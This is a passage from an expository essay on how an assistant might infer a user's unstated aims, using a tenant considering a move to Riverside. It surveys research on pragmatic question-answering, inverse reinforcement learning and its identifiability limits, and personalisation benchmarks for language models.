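The more carefully the system assumes a tenant chose her question, the more literally it should read it. This works if she has thought about the whole move and needs only one number. But if she has never considered the commute, a literal reading is badly wrong, because her question is narrow as a result of what she overlooked.

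### Questions that serve a decision

Maximising information about her goal is slightly odd, since most people who ask about rent want to do something with the answer. Robert van Rooy argued in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003) that people ask questions because the answers help them decide. A decision problem, in the usual sense, consists of the actions open to someone, the possible states of the world and their probabilities, and the utility of each action in each state. He also used decision problems to interpret questions whose wording leaves their meaning partly open.

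Suppose a tenant who cares only about money knows that moving would add 260 a month to her commuting costs, and thinks it would cut her rent by either 200 or 300, with equal chances. Without asking which, she should stay, because moving would lose her 10 a month on average. If she asks, she moves only if the answer is 300, which gains her 40 a month. She expects that answer half the time, so asking is worth 20 a month to her on average.

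A tenant who cared only about rent would move whether the saving was large or small, so knowing its size wouldn't affect the decision. If people ask questions to help them decide, then a question about the size of a saving suggests that the person asking is weighing it against something else. On this view, the high chance of asking about rent in the first row of the table must come mostly from people who want the figure for another purpose, such as a budget.

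In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, van Rooy applied the idea to questions that could call for either one example or a full list. Which answer is complete depends on the decision the person asking has to make. If the tenant asks where she can catch a bus in Riverside, she probably needs one convenient stop. A council officer checking the area's transport might ask the same question but need every stop.

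If the tenant has forgotten the commute, though, the system can reason back from her question only to the choice as she sees it. To find the choice she really faces, the system must also assume that people overlook things, and it needs some idea of what they tend to miss.

### What shopkeepers tell a caller

People answering real questions seem to reason about why the other person is asking. In one experiment in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), an assistant telephoned 30 California merchants and asked, "Do you close before seven tonight?" A yes or no would have answered the question, but only 13 per cent of the merchants stopped there. Another 57 per cent added the closing time, and 27 per cent gave only the time.

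The restaurant calls are the most revealing. The caller asked each of 200 restaurants one of four questions about credit cards, and small changes in wording had large effects. This is how often the restaurants that could have said yes went on to tell her which cards they took:

| Question | Restaurants that could say yes | Told her which cards they took |
|---|---|---|
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 32 | 6% |
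| Do you accept American Express cards? | 20 | 0% |
| Do you accept credit cards? | 45 | 54% |
| Do you accept any kinds of credit cards? | 39 | 89% |

Clark explained the pattern by the plans that would lead a caller to each wording. Five cards were in common use. Someone who names Master Charge probably carries that card and perhaps one other, so a yes is all she needs. Someone who carries all five would say "credit cards". "Any kinds" suggests that she has several but not all, and needs to check whether the restaurant accepts one of hers. The restaurateur works this out partly from the phrases the caller could have used but didn't, much as a listener does with the blue square.

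Some of the other answers dealt with things the caller hadn't asked about. Of the restaurants that had to answer no to the general questions, 38 per cent mentioned personal cheques, but none of those that could say yes did. Restaurants that took only one card always named it, while only 60 per cent of those that took all five said which they accepted. Clark follows Grice in explaining that a bare yes would imply that the restaurant took the major cards generally. A few restaurateurs said that they accepted cards but were closed that night. That answer has the same form as telling the tenant that her rent would fall by 200 but getting to work would cost her 260 more.

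The businesses in these calls were talking to a possible customer, so they had a commercial reason to be helpful. The letting agent in the Riverside example may have the opposite incentive, since mentioning the commute could lose him a tenant. The calls are good evidence that people can infer a plan from a question, but weaker evidence that they will share everything relevant to that plan.

### Bourbon and the prior

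Clark also varied what the merchant knew about the caller while keeping the question the same. The caller asked 100 liquor merchants, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (a fifth is a bottle that holds a fifth of a gallon). Half of them first heard "I want to buy some bourbon" and the rest heard "I've got $5 to spend." Merchants included a yes or no in 48 per cent of answers after the first opening and 66 per cent after the second. The caller with $5 evidently seemed more interested in whether she could afford the bottle.

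Hawkins and colleagues reproduced part of this result by changing only their model's prior over the caller's goals. The caller may want to learn the price, whether it is above $5, or whether the shop takes credit cards. The credit card goal always has a probability of 40 per cent. The other two goals split the remaining 60 per cent equally after the neutral opening, but nine to one in favour of the $5 question after "I've got $5 to spend". This change raises the probability of a correct yes-or-no answer from 0.44 to 0.49 and lowers that of the exact price from 0.18 to 0.11.

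They say Clark found that exact prices were more common after the neutral opening. That is true only of merchants who gave just the price, who made up 48 per cent after the neutral opening and 32 per cent when the caller said she had five dollars. Counting everyone who mentioned the price, the figures are almost the same, at 68 and 66 per cent. A third of the merchants told the caller with five dollars that the bottle cost more and then told her the price. The model can't represent this because its answers are either a price or a yes or no, never both. These merchants seem to have been unsure what she wanted and covered both possibilities in one short sentence, which the tenant's system could often do too.

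### The poodle behind the gate

Inferring something from what a person didn't ask assumes that she chose her question with some care. Hawkins and colleagues used a guessing game to test how people choose questions and how they respond to them. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates. One player wanted to find a particular animal and could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?" The other knew where all the animals were and could open one gate. The researchers recruited 125 people and excluded 11 who said they were confused. Each of the rest made choices in both roles.

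If the question is "dog?", either dog would be a literal answer. Most players revealed the poodle, because someone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. For the same reason, they answered "pet?" with the cat and "animal?" with the whale. The model that reasons about the asker's goal had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers, against 0.8 for a version that only answers the explicit question. Each correlation rests on just 16 points, with one parameter fitted to the data, but the weaker model also wrongly predicts that "animal?" will lead people to open all four gates equally often.

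The results for askers were less clear. A second experiment, with 40 people after exclusions, used a dalmatian, a poodle and a cat. The asker wanted either the dalmatian or the poodle but could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?" Someone looking for the poodle should ask "cat?", because a listener who knows the rules will see that she would have said "dalmatian?" if she had wanted the dalmatian, and will show her the poodle. People tended to choose "cat?" over both rounds, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), and they showed no preference in the first round alone.

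People who answer questions seem to read more into the asker's choice of words than askers put into it. An earlier version of the game also suggests this. Its instructions didn't encourage players to take the other side's perspective, and its results looked like a mixture of literal and inferential players. In the tenant's case, this counts against a high α, because rent may simply have been the first thing that came to mind.

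### No iced tea

The guessing game used an artificial list of questions, whereas *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) used everyday scenes. In one, a customer asks for iced tea, but the bartender has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. The study collected free-text answers to 30 such scenes from 158 people. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that 52 per cent of answers offered only the best substitute, here iced coffee, and 18 per cent included a similar but less suitable option, such as soda. Another 20 per cent offered nothing, 10 per cent listed everything, and almost nobody suggested just the wine.

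Iced coffee resembles iced tea, though, so these people could have been choosing similar drinks without considering what the customer wanted. A second experiment separated the two explanations. Each of its 12 scenes came in two versions that had the same options but gave the asker different purposes. In an invented example, a sturdy chair would help someone who asks to borrow a ladder to change a light bulb, but not someone who needs the ladder to rescue a cat from a roof. People changed their suggestions to fit the purpose.

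Tsvilodub and colleagues later asked 50 people to explain why such an answer was reasonable. Of the explanations, 43 per cent appealed to the asker's goals or preferences, another 20 per cent to features that mattered for those goals, and 21 per cent to general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for their theory, which seems right, since people can explain an answer well without having produced it that way.

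Language models of the time did much worse unless the prompt included a worked example. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the second set of scenes to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Some prompts included an example from another scene, with a good answer, an explanation of why that answer suited the asker, or both.

| Who answered | Offered only the best substitute | Listed everything |
|---|---|---|
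| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3, explanation only | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3, model answer only | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3, both | 45% | 9% |

Without an example, GPT-3 behaved much like Karnofsky's program that prints its whole prediction. Giving it one example answer did more to stop this than explaining the reasoning, so GPT-3 may have improved as much by copying a format as by working out what the customer needed. These results are dated, because the models people use now are far more capable. The test is still a good one, though, because a system that lists every option has not worked out why the person asked, even if the right option is in the list.

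### Getting the speaker model from a language model

Until recently, someone had to write out every possible aim, question and answer before a model of this kind could run. A person can do that for a choice of three drinks, but not for everything a tenant might have in mind.

In a 2025 paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues started from a version of the theory that follows van Rooy, in which the asker has a decision problem and the person answering tries to infer it. In the fullest version of their system, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes goals the customer might have, other questions she could have asked and answers she could get. It also rates how useful each option would be for each goal, from 0 to 100. Ordinary probability calculations then combine the proposals and ratings into an answer.

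They compared each version's spread of answers with people's. The two that came closest were the fullest version and one that asked the language model directly how likely someone with a given goal would be to ask that question. That likelihood is P(request | aim), for which the Riverside table used made-up numbers. A single prompt that described all the reasoning and left the language model to carry it out did worse than either. The language model was also unreliable at judging whether an answer was true in the scene, though that sounds easy.

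This is encouraging for the tenant. A system could estimate how likely someone who cares about travelling time would be to mention only rent, and use that to calculate how likely she is to care about it. Nobody would have to write the list of possible aims by hand. But these tests can't establish that the inferred aims are right. The customers in the scenes are fictional, so they had no real aims to check against, and the tests measure only agreement with what other people would have said. If most people would forget to mention the commute, a system could match their answers perfectly by leaving it out too.

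### Evidence beyond a single question

An instruction can also reveal a lasting preference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." A system that only follows instructions books that flight and learns nothing for the next trip. The paper's system assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right action and partly to reveal what they like, so it also raises its estimate of how much she likes JetBlue. In a flight-booking task, it inferred preferences more accurately than a method that first turned the words into an action and then used that action to estimate the preference. It was also better at predicting the best choice among flights it hadn't seen.

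The two-step method loses information because different sentences can lead to the same action. Whether the tenant says "show me the flat by the station" or "show me the cheap one", the record of which flat she viewed could be the same. Only her words suggest whether she cares about the train or the price. Words could still mislead if, for example, a traveller mentioned JetBlue because it was the only airline leaving before noon.

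Actions can in turn clarify vague words. Someone who asks for "the key" while walking towards a red door, for example, probably wants the key that opens it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, describes a system called CLIPS that uses both a person's actions and her words to update a single set of probabilities over her goals. A language model estimates how likely she would be to say those words if she had a given goal, and a planner calculates how well her movements fit it. In tests in a grid of locked doors and keys and in a simulated household, CLIPS identified goals far more accurately than systems that used only actions or took the instruction literally, and than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. Its estimates also correlated strongly with the judgements of human raters.

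Suppose the tenant looked up train fares from Riverside ten minutes before she asked about the rent, and that people who care about total outgoings, or about money and time, do this four times in ten, while people who care about rent alone do it one time in twenty. If the search and the question were independent clues once her aim is known, adding the search to the first Riverside calculation would cut the probability that she cares about rent alone from 0.28 to about 0.05, which would be a strong reason to tell her about the commute. But a tenant who has just looked up the fare may be asking about the rent because it is the only figure she still needs, so the two clues aren't independent.

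## Check what requests and choices cannot reveal

All the calculations so far have used a speaker model supplied in advance, such as the assumption that a tenant who cares about her total outgoings asks about rent three times in ten. A system that had to learn both the speaker model and what she cares about from her behaviour would face a much harder problem. Observing her for longer, or observing everyone else as well, would not solve it.

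### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function* that scores each step a machine takes. The machine then looks for the *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns the highest total. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the policy a person follows. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and described all the reward functions for which a given policy is best.

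The method can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool, serves people better when its recommendations draw on a few values inferred from their driving.

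The set of reward functions that Ng and Russell described always includes at least one useless member, a reward of zero for every outcome. It makes all policies equally good, so it fits whatever a person does. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible way to break a tie, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen function is the person's own.

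Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the scale of a person's rewards, since doubling them all leaves her ranking of her options unchanged. Observing more of her choices can reduce the rest. Suppose a tenant turns down a flat that would save her 150 a month overall but add an hour's travel a day, then accepts one that would save her 250 for the same extra hour. If she understood both offers and chose the better option each time, she values avoiding that daily hour at between 150 and 250 a month.

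When choices unfold over time, they leave another ambiguity, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, adding 9.90 to the tenant's reward for reaching the station and subtracting 10 when she leaves one step later would not change what she does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later loss of 10 is worth 9.90 on arrival, so the two cancel. More generally, behaviour stays the same when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that rewards for actions remain ambiguous in this way "regardless of how rich the data is", even for an observer who knows the rule by which the person chooses.

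*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that if a person follows a softmax rule, the logarithm of the probability of each of her actions is itself a reward function that reproduces her behaviour exactly. For a tenant who takes the bus four days in five and the train on the fifth, this function gives log 0.8 to the bus and log 0.2 to the train. It fits perfectly, but it only restates how often she takes each one, so it wouldn't help in deciding what to tell her about Riverside.

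### Three tenants who do the same thing

These ambiguities arise even when the observer knows how well the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. Together they produce her policy π:

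p(R) = π

The observer wants to infer a person's reward function R but sees only their policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by letting the observer know all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π regardless.

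Suppose a tenant in the Riverside case asks how moving will change her rent, hears that it will fall by 200, and moves. At least three kinds of tenant could have done this.

| Tenant | What she wants | How she chooses | What moving is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Low rent, and nothing else | Takes the best option | 200 |
| Forgetful | Low total outgoings | Takes the best option, but overlooks commuting costs | −60 |
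| Perverse | High rent | Takes the worst option by her own standards | −200 |

An observer could mention the commuting costs and see whether the tenant changes her mind. The forgetful tenant would, while the careful one would move anyway. But a fourth tenant who wants only low rent might also change her mind, because she loses her nerve whenever anyone mentions buses. The reminder would then have led her to a worse choice. The observer can tell her apart from the forgetful tenant only by assuming that people choose better when they know more.

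The perverse tenant is one example of a general problem. If we reverse both a person's wishes and her planner, so that she chooses what she likes least, her behaviour stays the same. For every explanation of what a person does, there is therefore another that fits equally well in which she wants the opposite.

In ordinary life, opposite wishes can lead to the same act. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, and he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win this hand for the money, having worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't have the tens. Or she may want to lose it to flatter Bob, because she is attracted to him and takes his confidence to mean that he has them.

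Looking at how Alice decides could settle what she wants. An Alice who wants to win estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while an Alice who wants to lose estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. This works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain that way. In his later research agenda, Armstrong tries to get this kind of evidence from partial preferences inside people's mental models.

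If an assistant assumes nothing about how rational a person is, it cannot guarantee a low loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that this preference doesn't rule out the perverse tenant, even though she looks needlessly complicated.

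They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair of planner and reward that fits a tenant's behaviour already contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

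- She wants nothing at all, and her planner is simply a list of what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner takes whatever earns most at once.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner takes whatever earns least.

Under the second of these, signing a lease that raises her expenses by 60 a month counts as a complete success because she did it.

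The true pair has to be longer, they argue, because it must also describe her mistakes. One well-known experiment found that people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of that effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the same detail for every other bias. If that is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations.

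This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Their evidence is mostly indirect. For example, philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule that separates what people want from the errors they make. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take only a short program.

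Even if the conjecture about the complexity of human error is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a tenant who wants lower outgoings from one who wants higher outgoings and always acts against that goal. The second description reverses both the goal and the way the tenant acts on it. In a program, that takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length, however long the program is.

### Christiano's lookup table

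Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this problem is wide open, even though it should be far easier than anything a real system faces.

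The table would show that the tenant asks about rent, moves to Riverside and complains in March about the price of her bus pass. A machine that copied the table would also choose Riverside. To give her better advice than she would give herself, it has to treat some of her behaviour as error and the rest as a guide to what she wants. Predictive accuracy can't show which behaviour is which, because a model in which she forgot the commuting costs and a model in which she didn't care about them until March can predict exactly the same behaviour. Christiano concludes that modelling human error is the main part of the problem rather than an afterthought.

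Most existing models treat people's errors as random noise around the best choice. But a tenant who forgets to count bus fares errs in a consistent direction, because every flat far from her work looks cheaper to her than it is. The more tenants like her a system observed, the more confident it would become in the wrong conclusion that tenants don't mind paying for buses, if it assumed their errors were random.

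Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer. He allows an exception for narrow tasks in which people choose fairly well and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the success with Google Maps, while he considers designing a city too broad. Choosing a flat falls somewhere in between, since fares are easy to add up but the value of living next door to a sister is hard to quantify.

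### How small errors grow

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much inaccuracy the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the usual models of behaviour. A model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no inaccuracy. The softmax rule tolerates some. If the action a person is most likely to take in each situation is her best one, a system that assumes softmax will still learn which actions are best for her, even if her probabilities follow some other rule. The forgetful tenant doesn't meet this condition, because she is most likely to move, and moving is a mistake.

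A stricter standard is to rank every possible policy as the person would. A system that assumes softmax can meet this standard even if it is wrong about α, the measure of how consistently people choose the better option, but not if it is wrong about anything else. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited observations, enough to know how often the person takes each action. A wrong α then scales all the inferred rewards together without changing their order. A single question provides no frequencies, so α still matters there, as when changing it from 1 to 3 completely changed the reading of the tenant's question.

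None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. The 2022 paper did not show how large the resulting errors could be, because it counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, measures the difference on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the account of consequences is even slightly wrong, the usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

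Suppose a system thinks the tenant's bus runs on time nine days in ten. Her choices then fit a tenant who doesn't care about punctuality just as well as one who values an on-time bus at 100 and a late one at −900, because 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. But if the bus is on time only 89 days in 100, the second tenant loses an average of 10 per journey, or 400 over forty journeys a month. The same error of one percentage point would cause a larger loss if she felt more strongly about punctuality.

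The same example also explains their finding that a reward function learned in one setting may mislead in a new one. A tenant who values punctuality at just 1 and minds lateness at 9 looks indifferent to punctuality where she lives now. If the Riverside bus is on time only eight days in ten, moving there would leave her another 40 a month worse off, and her present behaviour would not have revealed this.

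These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. For instance, Skalse and Abate prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to almost opposite reward functions. This can happen when preferences are weak, since a person who slightly prefers the bus behaves very much like one who slightly prefers the train. Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't include strength of feeling, so confusing these two people counts as a huge error, though neither would lose much by it.

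The punctuality example also works only because the system considers every possible reward function. If it considers only functions of rent, commuting costs and travel time, none of them has a term for punctuality that could be wrong. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates in this way could avoid some of their results, provided that the true reward function is still among them. If the tenant hates late buses, the true reward function includes punctuality, so this restriction would exclude it.

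Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. If so, more accurate models of behaviour would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that it relies on a mathematical condition Hong and colleagues never show to be typical. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because doubling every reward then counts as an error even though it changes no decision.

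Those criticisms seem fair, but the hopeful result still has some use. Its assumptions could plausibly hold for a system that fits a three-term formula to many well-understood choices, but almost certainly not for a general assistant that tries to infer everything a person wants.

Some experiments support the hopeful side as well. In their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and others in which more accurate models of human bias led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also cite Freedman and others, who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The tenant's slow bus would be an example if she had never heard of the train.

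A system gets no automatic warning when its model of behaviour is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the inferred reward is still well defined in that case but need not be the person's own. The system would produce a precise figure for *v* even if it had misunderstood her.

### Assumptions, speech and modest answers

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Two would help a lot with the tenant. The first is that people who want to save on rent usually want to save on bus fares too, which makes the careful and perverse tenants unlikely. The second is that people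 choose better when they know more, which allows a reminder about the commute to count as a fair test.

Assumptions of this kind can work in practice. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. This lets the system infer someone's goal even when the attempt fails. Language models may also supply such assumptions, because they have learned from so much human writing about motives.

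The theorem still holds despite this reply, because observing behaviour cannot confirm the added assumptions when the explanations they exclude predict the same behaviour. Shared judgement is also limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently, and in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Few people would dispute that the tenant wants to keep her 60 a month, but they would disagree much more about whether her impatience with travelling is a preference to respect or a habit she would be better off without.

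A second reply is that people can explain their choices. The tenant can say, "Oh, I forgot about the bus fares," and settle in one sentence what a year of watching her might not. Lin and colleagues found with their flight bookings that speech carries information that actions lose. Formally, though, speaking is also an action, so the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and Christiano's table already include it. The perverse tenant remains a mirror image when she speaks, because she would say whatever served her wishes worst.

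If we assume only that the tenant is usually sincere and knows roughly what she wants, her remark immediately rules out the careful tenant, whereas her choices would have to include several well-matched flats before the system could learn as much from them. What she says therefore resolves most of the everyday ambiguity about her aims. It doesn't help when she is wrong about herself, and her word alone can't establish that she is sincere.

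The third reply seems the strongest for a question about rent, because the system can give a useful answer while knowing much less than the tenant's whole utility function. Suppose it adds that her commuting costs would rise by 260. The careful tenant moves anyway and has lost a few seconds. The forgetful tenant stays put and saves 60 a month. The perverse tenant, who thinks only about rent, does what she would have done before. The system has given all three a suitable answer without finding out which of them was asking.

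It could still go wrong. The forgetful tenant's opposite wants to spend more each month and reliably fails. The reminder would persuade her to stay, leaving her worse off by her own standards. The same goes for the tenant who loses her nerve when buses are mentioned. The system still has to assume that what it tells people will generally help them get what they want. This is a very mild assumption, which librarians and railway clerks also make.

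Researchers have begun to build the same idea into the mathematics. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the player's, instead of trying to recover the exact one. The paper also finds situations in which the available observations cannot guarantee even an approximate match. The tenant's case raises the same difficulty if she asks whether she should move. Mentioning the 260 requires no estimate of *v*, but a recommendation does if her sister lives in Riverside.

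## Fill in what the person did not state

Whether the tenant with a sister in Riverside should move depends on *v*, the monthly value she puts on an hour a day, which she doesn't give in her question about rent. To recommend anything, the system has to estimate *v* from other information. It can use what tenants generally want, what she has said before, how she has already arranged her life, and the circumstances of her request.

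### What most people would want

A language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, including many complaints about commuting, so it can predict fairly well what tenants want before this tenant types anything. That prediction is the prior in the Bayesian calculation. Developers rely on it heavily. For example, a developer writing the standing instructions for a travel assistant may ask for a friendly tone but not mention visa reminders, expecting the model to provide them as a human travel agent would.

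In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such unstated requirements. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), they collected 20 requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they used automatic checks to measure how often the answers also met the other ten. They counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if its answers met that requirement more than 98 per cent of the time.

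| Unstated requirements | Share the models guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |

The tenant's commuting costs are a conditional requirement because they matter only to people whose journey would change. On these figures, models are worst at identifying unstated requirements of this kind, and missing this one would hurt her.

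The models' guesses could also get worse between versions. When developers moved to a newer version of the same model, performance dropped by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share of stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to write answers that readers could skim. An assistant that mentions the commute today could therefore stop after an update, even if nobody changed its instructions. Stating every requirement does not fully solve this, because performance fell by as much as 19 per cent as prompts included more requirements. Yang and colleagues did better by working out which requirements a model already met and stating only the rest.

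The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest guessed more than the weakest, so newer models probably guess even more.

### The average tenant and the typical mother

A guess that is accurate on average can be wrong for every individual tenant. Suppose half of tenants don't mind an extra hour's travel a day and the other half would pay 300 a month to avoid it, so the average is 150. If the tenant values living next door to her sister at 200 a month, moving scores −60 − 150 + 200 = −10, and the system advises her to stay. But no tenant values the hour at 150. Half would gain 140 a month by moving and the others would lose 160, so the choice matters a good deal to all of them, even though the average makes it look almost even.

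According to *APM* (2026), language models typically answer for the average user in this way, at least in matters of style. The paper's test links users to preferences arbitrarily, so a model can beat the baseline only by learning from a user's own conversations. *APM* also reports that language models grading the answers gave high grades to good writing in general, whether or not it suited the person. A developer who relied on such grades could easily mistake good writing for evidence that an assistant understood each tenant.

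Knowing which groups the tenant belongs to lets the system use the average for a smaller group. Suppose seven in ten parents of school-age children mind an extra hour's travel. It is then reasonable to start by guessing that a mother minds, but she may provide better evidence. If she remarks that she likes reading on the bus, and parents who don't mind the journey are ten times as likely to make such a remark, the probability that she minds falls from 0.70 to about 0.19. A system that still argues against Riverside because she is a mother is stereotyping her. Even without the remark, the guess is wrong for three parents in ten, who will keep getting advice meant for parents who mind the journey.

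*VIBE-Bench* (2026) examines a related mistake, treating a fact in someone's profile as a preference. It found that current personalisation methods favour preferences that resemble the profile in meaning, and have trouble when the true preference is connected to the profile but involves a different concept. A tenant whose profile mentions a love of trains might then seem to want a long rail commute, when she needs a spare room for her model railway. The benchmark doesn't test group membership, but the same mistake could plausibly lead to assumptions about someone's tastes from a label like "student" or "pensioner".

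### What she has said before

The tenant's own remarks are usually better evidence than any group she belongs to, provided the system uses them. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called PrefEval from 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, written so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, someone says she doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The researchers inserted unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations between the preference and the question.

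After only ten exchanges, most of the models respected the preference less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers then added one sentence reminding the model to consider what the user had said she preferred. These are the results for three of the strongest models on questions about restaurants:

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
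| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the last row is still useful. With 300 exchanges in between, a general reminder raised o1-preview's score from 14 to 98 per cent, so the model could evidently find the preference but rarely did so without being prompted. Reminders and similar prompts also led some models to invent user preferences.

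More recent studies give as much attention to systems that overuse what they remember about a user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether a model can leave out personal details that don't belong in an answer. For instance, a hotel recommendation should not mention the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. *PersEvalBench* (2026) includes a user who refuses to see tribute bands and now wants a restaurant for her parents' anniversary. The faulty answer recommends a restaurant's "original" branch and compares this to her rule about concerts. In another case, a parent says that money is no concern for a child's birthday party, but the system infers a tight budget because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. Skipping the trip is evidence about the parent's budget, but the direct statement about this party should outweigh it.

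*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts such cases by whether a remembered preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it for a given question. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may help with one about dinner, whereas vegetarianism should always govern the choice of dinner. Suppose the tenant has said that she likes south-facing rooms and can't climb stairs. Neither fact matters if she asks how moving would affect her rent. If she asks for a list of flats, the system should exclude any that require climbing stairs and use her liking for south-facing rooms only to order the rest. If it filtered for south-facing rooms first, it could leave her with only top-floor flats.

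### A preference she has outgrown

In March the tenant says she needs to be home when her daughter gets back from school. In September she mentions driving her daughter to university. She never adds that she can now come home later, because that is obvious to her.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this sort of change. It uses 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a woman who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. Each question offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of them suits the old preference.

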